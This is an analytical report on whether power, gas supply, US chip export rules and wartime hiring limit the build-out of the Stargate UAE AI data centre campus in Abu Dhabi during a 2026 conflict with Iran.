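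The plans unveiled for the campus also included nuclear power. Barakah's four reactors have a combined capacity of 5.6 GW and produced 39 TWh in 2024. The Stargate cluster could use 29% of that output. But Barakah's electricity already goes to other customers, so assigning some of it to the campus would only make those customers rely more on gas. Additional reactors could add supply, but MEED reported in 2025 that the tender for them might slip by a year or two. If they took as long to build as the first four, they would open in the mid-2030s at the earliest.

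| Source | Capacity | Latest known stage | Expected | Place in the campus schedule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Al Dhafra gas plant | 1 GW | Under construction, December 2025 | 2027 | Too late for the first 200 MW, in time for the full 1 GW |
| Masdar–EWEC solar and batteries | 1 GW continuous | Clearing the site, July 2026 | 2027 | The same, with little room for delay |
| Barakah | 5.6 GW | Running | Complete since 2024 | Available now, but other customers use it |
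| More reactors at Barakah | Undecided | No contract | Mid-2030s or later | Only for later parts of the campus |

If the first halls open in December 2026, neither new plant will be ready, so the existing grid will have to supply them. Including cooling, the halls need about 260 MW, or 1% of Abu Dhabi's installed capacity, and demand in December is far below its summer peak. A shortage of generating capacity is therefore very unlikely in this phase. A late substation could still delay it, and neither Khazna nor TAQA has published a date for the grid connection.

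The 1 GW cluster should also have enough generation if one of the two plants opens roughly on time. Epoch's median date for the cluster is January 2028, so supply would first be under serious strain that summer, when cooling pushes demand to its peak and gas turbines produce less power because warm air is thinner.

The other 4 GW would need much more than these plants. EWEC has ordered Taweelah C, a 2.6 GW combined-cycle plant, from a group led by TAQA, according to OGN's *Taqa reports 9.7pc rise in first-half 2026 net income* (2026). EWEC has also raised its 2030 solar target from 10 GW to more than 17.5 GW, and the Gulf states plan to expand the UAE's link to their shared grid to about 3.5 GW by early 2027, according to Chambers. These projects will also have to supply other customers. Abu Dhabi's energy department expects to double installed capacity to 50 GW by 2050, according to The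 National's *Abu Dhabi’s power demand to double by 2050 amid rapid economic expansion*. The full campus and its cooling would take about a quarter of the added capacity.

Spreading the later data centres around the country would change where transmission lines are needed. EWEC's programme includes links between new plants and new demand in Abu Dhabi, but a site in the mountains of Ras Al Khaimah or Fujairah might need stronger lines from the south. Without them, the UAE might have plenty of generating capacity but lack power at the sites it had chosen for safety.

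### What the war did to gas and power

Iran attacked the Shah gas field on 16 March and the Habshan gas processing complex two days later. Both were out of action on 20 March, according to MEES. Habshan matters more for electricity because it collects gas from Abu Dhabi's fields, removes impurities and sends the gas to domestic users. Its operator, ADNOC Gas, meets 60% of the UAE's gas needs, according to *UAE President chairs ADNOC Board of Directors meeting at Habshan Complex* (2025) on Mohamed bin Zayed's website.

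Habshan restarted within about a week. bne IntelliNews' *UAE restarts key gas plant as Hormuz disruption curbs LNG exports* cites an unnamed person who said the restart and Qatari gas had kept the domestic network fully supplied. The UAE was meanwhile exporting very little liquefied natural gas because ships could not get through the strait. The Qatari gas comes through the Dolphin pipeline, which starts at Ras Laffan, a complex that Iran had just hit. An attack that stopped both sources at once would have been much more serious.

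Debris from an interception halted operations at Habshan again on 3 April (Di Paola, 2026, *Abu Dhabi Halts Operations at Main Gas Facility After Attack*). In May, the complex was running at 60% of capacity. ADNOC Gas hoped to reach 80% by the end of 2026 and full capacity in 2027 (New Era, 2026, *UAE gas complex to resume after attacks*).

If all of ADNOC Gas's domestic supply passed through Habshan, losing 40% of the plant would remove nearly a quarter of the gas the country needs, about as much as eight power plants the size of Al Dhafra would burn. The true loss is smaller because the company has other processing plants, but even half as much would affect the electricity supply far more than the first phase of Stargate UAE. Financial forecasts also suggest a lasting reduction. In August, Sadh (2026) reported for S&P Global that analysts expected ADNOC Gas's total sales volume to fall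 by 29% in 2026 and its domestic gas revenue by 23%. The revenue figure reflects both price and quantity, so it does not show how much less gas reached domestic customers.

The UAE has so far avoided a large blackout. Abdulaziz Alobaidli of Abu Dhabi's energy department told The National in August that the conflict had not interrupted power or water supplies or damaged any of the department's assets. He was defending his department's planning, but a large blackout would have been impossible to hide, and his statement fits the account of gas supply in March. It does not cover individual buildings, and the drones that hit Amazon's data centres did cut their power.

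Nor does it seem to cover Barakah. On 17 May a drone hit an electrical generator outside the power station's inner security perimeter and started a fire. Unit 3 lost its outside power supply and relied on emergency diesel generators for about 24 hours, according to the Arms Control Association (2026). Those generators power only the reactor's own pumps and safety systems. The UAE's nuclear regulator said all the units were operating as normal, as reported in PBS's *Drone attack starts fire at UAE nuclear power plant*, so the strike may not have reduced output. But operators may have to shut down a reactor for safety even if an attack leaves it undamaged, and each reactor supplies about 1.4 GW, slightly more than the whole Stargate cluster would use.

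The Next Web's *The Gulf was supposed to power the AI boom* states that "UAE gas prices jumped 30% for consumers in April" and treats this as a sign that cheap power for data centres is no longer certain. This widely repeated figure concerns a different fuel from the gas used to generate electricity. It probably came from the official price list for that month, which Gulf Today (2026) published.

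| Fuel, per litre | March 2026 | April 2026 | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Super 98 petrol | Dh2.59 | Dh3.39 | 31% |
| Special 95 petrol | Dh2.48 | Dh3.28 | 32% |
| E-Plus 91 petrol | Dh2.40 | Dh3.20 | 33% |
| Diesel | Dh2.72 | Dh4.69 | 72% |

"Gas" here almost certainly means gasoline (petrol). The government committee that sets these prices follows the world oil price and adds distributors' costs, according to Khaleej Times' *UAE announces fuel prices* (2026). The committee does not set the price of the natural gas that power stations burn, so the rise is not evidence that electricity became more expensive for data centres. The jump in diesel prices did affect the campus, because cranes, trucks and backup generators run on diesel.

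Evidence about the war's effect on power equipment is thin. The Masdar project is the most exposed to shipping delays. It needs more than 8 million solar panels and around 3,000 container-sized battery units, mostly from China, and the main ports of Abu Dhabi and Dubai lie inside the strait. Ships can unload at Fujairah or Khor Fakkan on the other coast, and trucks can take the cargo across the country, but this is slower and Iran has attacked Fujairah. Still, 13 banks went ahead with $5.1 billion of loans, which Masdar announced five days after the truce collapsed. The banks must have thought the project could be finished, though not necessarily on time.

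### The rules on buying clean power

In the United States and Europe, large technology companies often arrange their own clean electricity through corporate power purchase agreements. A company signs a contract of perhaps 15 years with the developer of a new wind or solar farm, and the developer borrows against the promised income to build it. In a "virtual" agreement, the company takes its electricity from the grid and settles the difference between an agreed price and the market price with the developer.

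The UAE allows neither kind, according to Wood Mackenzie. EWEC buys the power in Abu Dhabi and resells it, and the government chooses who builds the large solar farms through auctions. Companies also cannot pay to use the public grid to bring in power from their own distant plants, a practice known as wheeling. Most countries in the region prohibit wheeling, according to Chambers.

Data centre operators have three options left. They can put solar panels on their roofs, with a limit of about 2 MW per plot in Dubai and 5 MW under Abu Dhabi's scheme for small connections. Five megawatts is about 2% of what the first phase of Stargate UAE needs, and the panels would produce that much only when the sun is high. They can buy certificates for renewable electricity that someone else has generated. Or, in Abu Dhabi, they can apply for a licence to generate their own power on or next to the site.

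Land limits the last option, a private power station on the site. The campus covers 10 square miles (26 square kilometres), and Masdar needs 60 square kilometres for panels that are meant to deliver 1 GW continuously. Even if panels covered the entire campus, with no room left for data centres, they would supply only a little over 400 MW. In practice, the station would have to burn gas.

Nicolas Groues, a consultant at Wood Mackenzie, calls the problem "policy, not engineering" and argues that private contracts would attract large investments. Wood Mackenzie advises companies on such deals, so it has an interest in the reform. The case for reform is stronger on climate than on speed. Amazon matches all its electricity with renewable energy, and Microsoft has promised to remove more carbon than it emits by 2030. Both will find these claims harder to support in a country where they cannot pay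 for new solar farms directly, because buying certificates from old plants instead adds no clean power to the grid.

The single-buyer system has also worked quickly. EWEC and TAQA signed the contract for Al Dhafra in April 2025, a month before the campus was announced, and work on the plant had begun by the end of the year. An American developer might have waited that long for a grid connection. The state also carries the risk that the data centres are never built, which a private solar developer would have to price in. As long as EWEC keeps ordering plants ahead of demand, the rules will affect who can claim the clean power more than how much electricity the campus gets. They would become an obstacle if EWEC planned for something like Wood Mackenzie's 6 TWh and the halls then opened on Epoch's schedule, because private buyers could not make up the difference.

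### How a power shortage would show

The clearest sign that electricity is the bottleneck would be a finished hall with its chillers and racks in place but no working power connection. Satellite pictures can help because substations and high-voltage lines are outdoors. A completed switchyard beside an unfinished hall would point to a different bottleneck. By early December 2026, no one had reported that a hall in Abu Dhabi was waiting for power, or that the first phase had been connected.

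Developers who cannot get enough power from the grid often generate their own. The Next Web reports that Elon Musk's xAI is spending $2.8 billion on gas turbines because it could not get clean energy fast enough. Turbines at the Abu Dhabi campus would suggest a similar shortage if they ran every day, but not if they stood idle, because the authorities have been considering spare power as protection against attack.

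A shortage in summer would be harder for outsiders to see. EWEC could ask the operators to reduce their load for a few hours on the hottest afternoons, and they would pause some training jobs and resume them at night. All the computers would be installed and connected, but they would produce less in August than in January. The drop would appear only in the operators' records, unless customers complained about slower service.

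A gas shortage would appear first outside the data centres. The government would probably cut gas to factories before it cut electricity to homes or to a project it had promised to the United States, and some power stations might switch to diesel. Either would mean the country was short of gas, even if the campus was still getting all the power it needed. A further delay in repairing Habshan would make both more likely in the summer of 2027, when air conditioning use peaks and Al Dhafra may also be starting to burn gas.

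## Obtaining the chips

GPUs came last on Bloch's list, but the UAE controlled them less than any other input. American export law covers Nvidia's AI chips wherever they are made, and the U.S. Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decides who in the UAE may have them.

A buyer first needs permission from BIS, either a licence for a particular sale or a standing exemption. It also has to convince American officials that it can keep the chips away from China and other barred users. Nvidia, which has more orders than it can fill, then assigns the buyer a share of its production. Server makers assemble the racks, a freight company carries them to the UAE, and technicians install them. A buyer can have an export licence without an allocation from Nvidia, or the reverse, so announcements of "approved" or "secured" chips often describe only one of these steps.

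### From licences to a list of approved companies

The deal of May 2025 would let the UAE import up to 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year, according to *AI Arrives In The Middle East* (Patel, Ontiveros and Kourabi, 2025). G42 would keep a fifth of them, and the rest would go to American companies. EnterpriseAM reported that the arrangement would last until 2027.

The licences came more slowly. In September 2025 American officials were still worried about the UAE's ties to China and had not settled the terms, according to Arab News' *Oil to algorithms* (2025). EnterpriseAM noted that the first shipments they approved that autumn included nothing for G42. Microsoft, by contrast, already had more than 21,000 GPUs in the country under licences from the Biden administration, and in September it obtained licences for over 60,000 more, according to Fortune (2025). Microsoft seems to have counted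 in equivalents of the A100, a chip from 2020, in which case the new licences covered fewer than 10,000 GB300s.

On 19 November 2025, the Commerce Department authorised G42 and Humain, a Saudi state-backed AI company, to buy up to 35,000 GB300s each (Hancock, 2026, *Gulf’s $AI Ambitions at Risk*). Patel and colleagues had expected G42 to order hundreds of thousands of GPUs for 2026.

On 10 July 2026, two days after the truce with Iran collapsed, BIS replaced case-by-case licensing with an exemption for named buyers. The rule, *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (Federal Register, 2026), cites the UAE's help in the war among its reasons.

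| Who wants the chips | Position since 10 July 2026 | Expiry |
|---|---|---|
| UAE government agencies | No licence needed | None |
| G42 and its cloud subsidiary Core42 | No licence needed | 6 April 2027 |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle, xAI and their subsidiaries | No licence needed | None |
| MGX, an Abu Dhabi AI investment company | Licence needed, but BIS intends to review applications favourably | – |
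| Aleria and other companies | Licence needed, unless BIS adds them to the list | – |

The exemption applies only if the company receiving the chips and every end user are on the list. Stargate UAE qualifies because G42, OpenAI and Oracle are all listed. The government's exemption does not cover state-owned companies or government contractors. A company can apply to BIS to join the list, and the Commerce Secretary has 30 days to decide.

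The rule sets no annual limit on the number of chips. But BIS wrote that access should come "without compromising U.S. digital infrastructure buildout", so officials may still object if Gulf orders seem to deprive American buyers of supply.

G42's exemption is temporary. To keep it without a new application, G42 and Core42 have to "become U.S. companies" by 6 April 2027. The law firm Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026) notes that the rule does not define this phrase. Al Bayan's *«وول ستريت جورنال»: «جي 42» تبحث بيع أسهم إلى مستثمرين أمريكيين* (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that G42 was considering selling some shares to American investors. It is unclear whether BIS would accept a minority sale, which would leave Sheikh Tahnoon in control.

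### Checking where the chips are and who uses them

The security conditions address two dangers. Someone could smuggle the chips to China, or a Chinese customer could rent chips that stay in Abu Dhabi. *Trump sblocca i chip per gli Emirati, nonostante il rischio cinese* (Mattone, 2026) reports that critics of the July rule feared Chinese rental.

Smuggling is easier to detect. Software on the servers can report their location, but Patel and colleagues warn that anyone with physical access to them can fake the signal. They recommend that inspectors make unannounced visits to count the servers. BIS keeps an export control officer in the UAE, so these checks need not depend entirely on inspectors flying in during a war.

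To prevent improper renting, the operator has to know who its customers really are, and an intermediary can hide that. Patel and colleagues cite the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, which made most of the processor dies for Huawei's AI chips on orders placed through another company. G42 has agreed to build a system, which it calls a "common operating picture", to show American officials how its clusters are used. Jacob Helberg, an American under secretary of state, told Congress in February that the system could provide "total transparency", according to The National's *UAE receives first shipment of Nvidia's advanced AI chips* (2026). UAE Embassy material describes the monitoring as continuous and verifiable. Both governments want the exports to continue, and neither has published an independent test of the system.

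### The shipment of May 2026 and Aleria's order

On Friday 8 May, four days before Semafor published the executives' remarks, the UAE's ambassador in Washington, Yousef Al Otaiba, announced that "the first batch of advanced chips" had reached the UAE. Essaid treated that Friday as the day of arrival, but the embassy's text of the ambassador's remarks, *Ambassador Al Otaiba Delivers Remarks at SCSP AI+ Expo* (2026), gives no arrival date, number of chips or recipient.

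The UAE already had some advanced GPUs before this batch. Besides Microsoft's stock, there was a cluster in Abu Dhabi of more than 4,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips, the family that includes the GB300, which Oracle (2025) had announced the previous November. The ambassador mentioned the new batch directly after the November approval, which he said was meant to make the campus possible. The batch was most likely the first delivery to G42 under that approval.

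Essaid instead connected the shipment with Aleria's agreement with Nvidia, finalised in March. The two companies had announced a partnership in October 2025, under which Aleria would install GB300 systems in the UAE. The March agreement was larger, but most of its chips were going to the United States. According to Aleria's press release of 19 March, *8,640 NVIDIA Blackwell Ultra GPUs to power sovereign AI workloads in US* (2026), the company would put 8,640 GPUs there, where they need no export licence, and might expand to 16,000. The UAE would get 28 racks of Vera Rubin, Nvidia's next generation, with 72 GPUs in each rack, or 2,016 in total.

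The National (2026) described the same deal as starting with thousands of Blackwell Ultra chips in the UAE. Aleria's release is better evidence of what the company ordered, and the newspaper may have combined the March order with the October one. The Vera Rubin racks are very unlikely to have been in the May shipment, because Nvidia planned to start delivering that generation in the second half of 2026. Any Aleria chips in that shipment were probably GB300s from the earlier agreement.

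DDN has since described the hardware allocations for its joint sites with Aleria as "already secured". That completes Nvidia's part of the process. Aleria is not on the July list, so it still needs a licence or a successful application to BIS for the chips going to the UAE.

Al Otaiba promised that more chips were coming, but officials have not published a count of deliveries since May. The July rule will make deliveries harder to track, because sales to listed companies no longer involve a licence that the Commerce Department might announce.

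### Getting the racks through a war zone

The first phase of Stargate UAE needs about 1,400 racks, with a total weight of roughly 2,000 tonnes. A large cargo plane carries about 100 tonnes, so about 20 flights could deliver them all, or perhaps twice as many if the planes run out of space before they reach their weight limit. Servers are so valuable for their weight that air freight adds little to their cost. Closing the Strait of Hormuz therefore matters much less for GPUs than for transformers, chillers and solar panels, which usually travel by sea.

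Attacks on airports are a greater threat to chip deliveries, and Iran hit several in March. Nvidia temporarily closed its Dubai office and had employees work remotely, according to TrendForce's *Middle East Escalation Hits Tech* (2026). The batch that the ambassador announced in May arrived within five and a half months of the approval, a period that included more than five weeks of heavy attacks. The war may have delayed it, but a wait of that length is also normal for a new Nvidia system.

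DW's *How the Iran war has disrupted Abu Dhabi's AI strategy* (2026) does not specify whether the hardware delayed by the blockades included chips. In October, Ruth Berry of Nvidia said the company's plans for the region "have not changed" (Combs, 2026, *AI plans 'have not changed' in Middle East despite Iran conflict*). Suppliers can be expected to reassure their customers, and shipments could be delayed even if plans remain the same. Still, no company has publicly reported losing GPUs in transit or cancelling an order because of the war.

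### How many chips the gigawatt needs

Chips differ in speed, so analysts compare sites in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100, a chip from 2022. Epoch AI projects that the first 200 MW will provide 253,000 H100-equivalents.

The number of chips can be estimated from the power supply. The New Arab's *'Stargate UAE' AI datacenter to begin operation in 2026* cites TrendForce's estimate of 140 kilowatts per GB300 rack, which is a little under 2 kW per chip. At that rate, 200 MW can run about 100,000 chips, the number The Times of Israel also gave for the first phase. Spread over 100,000 chips, 253,000 H100-equivalents is about 2.5 per chip, which matches the GB300's rated speed in the 8-bit arithmetic that Epoch uses. The first phase would use one year of G42's reported allowance.

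Epoch expects the full gigawatt to provide 2,021,000 H100-equivalents by January 2028, of which the 800 MW built after the first phase would supply 1,768,000. If the first phase opens in December 2026, an allowance of 100,000 chips a year would cover about 108,000 chips in the remaining 13 months, so each chip would have to match about 16 H100s to meet Epoch's estimate.

| Chip | H100-equivalents per chip | Chips needed to add 1,768,000 | Years of G42's allowance |
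|---|---|---|---|
| GB300 | 2.5 | 700,000 | 7 |
| Rubin | 8.8 | 200,000 | 2 |
| Chip fast enough for the allowance | 16.3 | 108,000 | 1.1 |

Even with unlimited licences, GB300s could not reach Epoch's figure, because 800 MW can power only about 400,000 of them. The same power supply could run enough Rubins, the GPUs in Aleria's Vera Rubin racks, to reach it. Nvidia rates each Rubin at about 17.5 quadrillion 8-bit operations a second, nearly nine times the H100. But G42 would need 200,000 Rubins, almost twice what the allowance permits in 13 months. A later version, Rubin Ultra, might come close to 16 H100-equivalents if Nvidia keeps to the design it announced in 2025, but Nvidia planned to release it in the second half of 2027, too late to fill eight halls by January.

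Epoch's projection matches 200,000 Rubins almost exactly. Epoch may have assumed that G42 could carry over unused allowances, which would give it 300,000 chips for 2025 to 2027, 100,000 of them GB300s and the rest Rubins. If Washington enforced the annual allowance strictly, 108,000 Rubins would bring the site to only about 1.2 million H100-equivalents, 60% of the projection. Chips would then clearly be the bottleneck, because those Rubins would draw perhaps 350 MW and leave more than half of the new capacity unused.

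This outcome is now unlikely, because the allowance was not the only way to supply the site. OpenAI and Oracle could draw on the 400,000 chips a year reserved for American companies, and the July rule lets both companies and G42 import chips with no stated limit. The old quota may survive as an informal understanding, since BIS describes the rule as consistent with the 2025 agreement. Even if it does, the full 500,000 chips would be more than enough for one gigawatt.

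### Whether chips were still short

In May 2026 the publicly known US approvals still covered too few chips for the first phase. Washington had approved 35,000 GB300s for G42, enough to fill only about 70 MW, or roughly a third of the phase. American partners may have held undisclosed licences for the rest. Without such licences, G42 could not have filled the halls even if builders had finished them that month. Bloch was therefore right to keep GPUs on the list. The chip problem was not over, though the executives' remarks could be read to mean that it was.

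But the halls were unfinished, so extra chips in May would have added no computing capacity at the campus. By the autumn, G42 could import as many chips as Nvidia would sell it, but the computers were still not running. The evidence since July favours the executives' broader point that chips alone would not get the project working.

Chip supply could again limit the buildout in 2027, when builders are due to finish the later halls. G42's exemption expires in April, nine months before Epoch expects the full gigawatt to be ready. Epoch thinks G42 will probably own the chips, so if BIS let the exemption lapse, G42 would have to apply for licences again or let OpenAI or Oracle import them. Sam Winter-Levy, a researcher at the Carnegie Endowment, told Arab News in 2025 that Washington could withdraw or limit licences later, but that Gulf states could respond by freezing payments or returning to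 Chinese suppliers.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who had personal ties to Gulf leaders, stepped down in November 2026 after a scandal. Members of Congress from both parties then pressed for tighter chip controls in the annual defence bill, according to Hancock. Winter-Levy expects Nvidia to honour its Gulf contracts but to check more carefully how customers use the chips.

Nvidia's production is the remaining constraint. Humain alone has said it plans to buy 600,000 Nvidia chips, and Morgan Lewis expects the UAE rule to become a template for other countries, which would add more buyers for the same supply. If Nvidia fell behind, finished data halls would stand partly empty. Cooling fans that stayed idle beside a working substation would be a visible clue.

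## Recruiting and keeping skilled workers during the war

The workers who install and run AI chips in the UAE are usually foreigners. Non-citizens make up about 90% of the population of Dubai and Abu Dhabi, according to EnterpriseAM. A war can shrink this workforce by prompting residents to leave or discouraging people elsewhere from coming. The G42 executive spoke only about newcomers, while most news coverage that spring was about departures.

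### Four groups of workers

G42 and Khazna have not published staff numbers by nationality or trade. The numbers below are rough estimates, except for the count of 5,000 people on the site in December 2025.

| Group | Needed for the first phase | Dependence on foreigners | Can they work from abroad? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Construction workers | More than 5,000 at the peak | Almost total | No |
| Data centre technicians | A few hundred | Very high | No |
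| Engineers who run clusters | Dozens, perhaps a few hundred | Very high | Partly |
| AI researchers | None to open the halls | High | Mostly |

Gulf builders recruit most of their labourers from South Asia, through agencies that can replace large numbers of workers. High-voltage electricians and pipefitters who know liquid cooling are harder to replace because their work requires years of experience.

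The technicians who look after the racks, power and cooling have to work on site. Some are permanent staff, and others work for the equipment makers and fly in for a few weeks during installation. Because of the war, the equipment makers' security departments may not let these visitors travel even if they are willing to, and in that case higher pay will not bring them.

Cluster engineers make thousands of GPUs work as one computer. Few people have done this with 100,000 GPUs, the number the first phase needs, and American AI companies compete to hire them. AI researchers, who design and train the models, are also scarce, but the data halls can open without them.

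### Residents who left

Three weeks into the war, bne IntelliNews' *Dubai faces expat exodus as war shatters safe-haven reputation* (2026) described the largest outflow of foreign residents from Dubai in decades. Goldman Sachs, Citi and other banks had told staff to work from home or relocate after Iran threatened American-linked banks and technology companies. The threat covered the kind of technology company that supplies Stargate UAE.

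About 30,000 British residents, or one in eight, were outside the UAE by 8 April, according to The New Arab's *One in eight Britons left UAE amid Iran war* (2026), which cites the Financial Times. The fraction seems to come from dividing 30,000 by the 240,000 Britons in the country before the war. That total included tourists, so the share of residents may have been higher. The article also gives a range of 10% to 15%.

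Dubai as a whole lost a much smaller share of its residents. Oman Observer, citing official data, reports that more than 60,000 left in March, about 1.3% of the 4.73 million people who lived there in July. On these figures, Britons were roughly ten times as likely to be away as the average Dubai resident. The two counts cover different places and periods, but those differences probably don't explain such a large gap.

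Pay and nationality are a more likely explanation. A British banker can work from London for a month, while many workers from poorer countries support relatives at home and would earn far less there. In an AFP report carried by Oman Observer, a Filipina mall worker said she made ten times more in the Gulf. A Syrian woman whose employer had cut her salary said she stayed because she "had no other option".

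Skilled residents from Asia and the Arab world also mostly stayed, according to *The Iran War and the Noncitizen Question in the GCC* (Siddiqui, 2026), a policy brief for the Gulf Labour Markets, Migration and Population programme. Siddiqui interviewed ten people in March and April. All were at least middle-class and in skilled work, and nine were non-citizens. Many said they trusted the government to protect them and thought of the Gulf as home. Some families could have afforded to leave but did not want to pay peak fares. Three interviewees were travelling when the war began, and two of them described being "stuck" in the countries whose passports they held.

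Siddiqui acknowledges that ten interviews cannot establish how common these feelings were. The sample also leaves out the people most relevant to the G42 claim, those deciding whether to move to the Gulf. Everyone interviewed already lived there and had friends, schools and habits that an engineer in California with an offer from Abu Dhabi would lack. Some had also been through the Gulf War of 1990–91.

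It is unclear how many of those who left meant to return. Nigel Lea, a security consultant in Dubai, told the Financial Times in early April that many had left only to ease anxiety and sort out schooling and childcare. Two weeks later, Lea described a "strategic repositioning" of professional families to Switzerland, Spain and Portugal, according to The New Arab's *Dubai economic model under strain as Iran war shakes confidence* (2026). Lea estimated that nearly 30,000 Britons had left but did not say how many would stay away.

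By September, 91% of professionals in a LinkedIn survey planned to remain in the UAE for the next six to twelve months, including 66% who "definitely" intended to, according to Aletihad's *Majority of UAE professionals plan to pursue career in country* (2026). The survey could not include people who had already left, so it makes the country look more attractive than it was. Still, a continuing exodus is hard to reconcile with 91% planning to stay after fighting resumed in July.

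### People who decided not to come

The best evidence on newcomers comes from GulfTalent, a recruitment website. It compared the number of professionals who registered each day to look for jobs in the Gulf in February, the last month before the war, and March, the first month of it. *Gulf job market activity dropped due to conflict, now recovering* (Gentle) reports the results.

| Where the jobseekers were | Change in daily registrations, February to March 2026 |
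|---|---|
| Already in the Gulf | −15% |
| Africa | −34% |
| Asia | −40% |
| Europe | −48% |
| All regions | −35% |

The fall was much larger among people abroad than among those already in the Gulf. GulfTalent attributes this to foreign news coverage, which was more alarming than most residents' daily experience. The decline inside the Gulf was small partly because hotel, shop and tourism workers who had lost their jobs were registering to find new ones.

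Part of the March decline was seasonal. Ramadan shortened working hours and Eid interrupted business, and registrations were lowest around Eid. But Gulf holidays do little to explain why registrations from Europe fell by almost half. European registrations kept falling in April, after the ceasefire, while those from most other regions rose.

These figures support the G42 executive's claim, with a qualification. How hard it is to hire depends on the number of jobseekers per employer. The number of companies posting jobs fell by 24% in March, so the number of new jobseekers per active employer was only about 14% lower than in February. By the end of April, registrations were at 81% of their February level and employers at 79%, so the ratio was back to about its February level two weeks before Semafor published the executive's remark.

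So if G42 was still struggling in May, a general shortage of professionals was probably not the reason. The shortage would have been in narrower groups, such as Europeans or the most sought-after engineers. However, GulfTalent did not break down the registrations by profession, and registering on a website is much easier than moving to Abu Dhabi.

Trefor Murphy, who runs the Dubai recruitment company Cooper Fitch, said the UAE and Saudi Arabia could still attract the "top 20%" of candidates, but that it was unclear how they would attract the top 1% and 5% again, according to EnterpriseAM's *GCC employers pivot to local talent pools amid regional uncertainty*. Laura Taylor, a partner at the recruitment company TENTEN Partners, wrote that leading technology and finance candidates no longer decided whether to relocate based only on the job and its benefits.

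Murphy grew more pessimistic within weeks. On 23 March EnterpriseAM quoted him as saying that no client had dropped its hiring plans and that every interview booked for the first week of the war had taken place. AGBI's *UAE faces talent squeeze as war dents hiring* (2026) reported that by mid-April he expected the country to need one or two quarters to rebuild trust even after a permanent ceasefire, and perhaps a year after a long conflict. Recruiters earn money when companies hire, so they have good reason to play down such problems, which makes his April remarks more credible than his March ones.

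But he could not measure the effect on job offers. He said some candidates always withdraw, and some had withdrawn because of the war. EnterpriseAM found it unclear whether total withdrawals had risen. His account is the closest any named recruiter has come to confirming the G42 executive's claim.

The UAE may have refused work permits to some workers who were willing to come. EnterpriseAM describes an Egyptian consultant who accepted a job in Dubai with the payments company Visa but whose work permit application failed three times. An agent mentioned a sudden rise in identical rejections and advised waiting a few months. To an employer, a post left empty by a permit refusal looks much like one that a candidate turned down out of fear.

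### Hiring figures and the demand for staff

Cooper Fitch also publishes a hiring index. Its best-known wartime result, a 12% fall in March, covers the whole Gulf. The quarterly results for the UAE were milder.

| Period in 2026 | Place | Change in hiring |
|---|---|---|
| First quarter | UAE | +1% |
| March | Whole Gulf | −12% |
| April | Whole Gulf | +13% |
| Second quarter | UAE | −4% |

Semafor's *UAE companies cut back on hiring as uncertainty over Iran war persists* (2026) reports that the second-quarter fall in hiring was the UAE's first in more than four years. It was much smaller than the 15% drop Murphy had thought possible. Hiring recovered in the third quarter and rose more than anywhere else in the Gulf, according to *Hiring in the UAE rebounds in third quarter despite uncertainty* (Nagraj, 2026). The truce had collapsed in the second week of that quarter, so renewed fighting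 did not stop companies in general from recruiting.

None of these figures separates a shortage of workers from a shortage of jobs. Companies hire fewer people when candidates refuse to come, but also when business is bad. Pay usually shows which is the cause, because employers who can't find workers raise wages. Many UAE employers instead cut salaries and hours and put staff on unpaid leave. EnterpriseAM's *Hiring plans soften as exposed industries like hospitality, trade eye hiring freezes* reports a ManpowerGroup survey in which 42% of employers planned to add staff in the third quarter and 25% planned to cut them. That 17-point gap was down from 60 points a quarter earlier.

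Most of that weakness was in industries with little connection to data centres. In April, The National (2026) quoted Murphy as saying that "the closer your job is linked to tourism, the worse your position is". In ManpowerGroup's survey, the information sector had a balance of 31 points, almost twice the national figure. *Jobs in GCC* (Khaleej Times, 2026) reports that hiring across the Gulf grew 5% for software roles and 6% for cybersecurity roles in the first quarter. In early July, when overall hiring was down, recruiters still listed technology among the fields in demand (Nagraj, 2026, *Hiring in the UAE ‘temporarily’ down, but likely to pick up soon*).

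AI companies could therefore be short of staff while the country as a whole had too many jobseekers. A laid-off hotel manager, for example, is unlikely to know how to configure a GPU network. Steady demand for technology workers and fewer applications from Europe are what one would expect if the G42 executive was right.

But these workers were already scarce before the war. *The missing piece in Dubai's AI strategy is talent* (Al Jaafari, 2026) cites a 2025 LinkedIn survey of the Middle East and North Africa in which more than half the recruiters had trouble finding people with the technical skills they needed. Al Jaafari, who runs an AI company, argues that experienced engineers and AI architects are among the hardest people to hire in the region. Demand for them will grow because in May Dubai gave its private sector two years to adopt AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks with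 little supervision.

Employers were also asking for AI skills more often. PwC's *The 2026 AI Jobs Barometer* (2026) reports that the number of UAE job postings requiring them rose by about 2,700 from 2024 to 2025. Across the Gulf, the share of professional vacancies requiring them nearly tripled in four years, according to TradeArabia's *AI hiring gains pace in Gulf, though most industries lag* (2026). Executives would probably have found AI engineers hard to recruit in May 2026 even without the war, and it is unclear how much harder the war made it.

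### What Dubai's population can hide

Dubai's population recovered to 4.73 million by July, but this is weak evidence against the claim that the war was keeping workers away, partly because the total isn't broken down by occupation. The invented numbers below show how a city could gain residents while losing engineers.

| | Engineers | Everyone else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left in March | 6,000 | 54,000 | 60,000 |
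| Arrived or returned by July | 3,000 | 67,000 | 70,000 |
| Net change | −3,000 | +13,000 | +10,000 |

The actual change in the mix of workers is unknown. The British figures and the GulfTalent data suggest that Europeans reacted more strongly than others. But nationality is a poor indicator of skill, and many of the UAE's engineers are Indian, Pakistani or Egyptian.

Returning residents also raise the population without being newcomers. EnterpriseAM puts the UAE's normal population inflow at 200,000 to 300,000 a year, or roughly 65,000 to 100,000 in four months. If many of those who fled in March came back, Dubai could pass its old total by July with far fewer new arrivals than usual. And the campus is in Abu Dhabi, which has its own labour market, although some people commute between the two cities.

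The campus needs too few specialists for a shortage of them to show up in the population count of a city of 4.73 million. Suppose G42 wants 40 network engineers and knows of 60 suitable candidates. If four in five accept, it fills every post after 50 offers. If only half accept, it runs out of candidates after filling 30 posts, and the 10 vacancies might delay a data hall.

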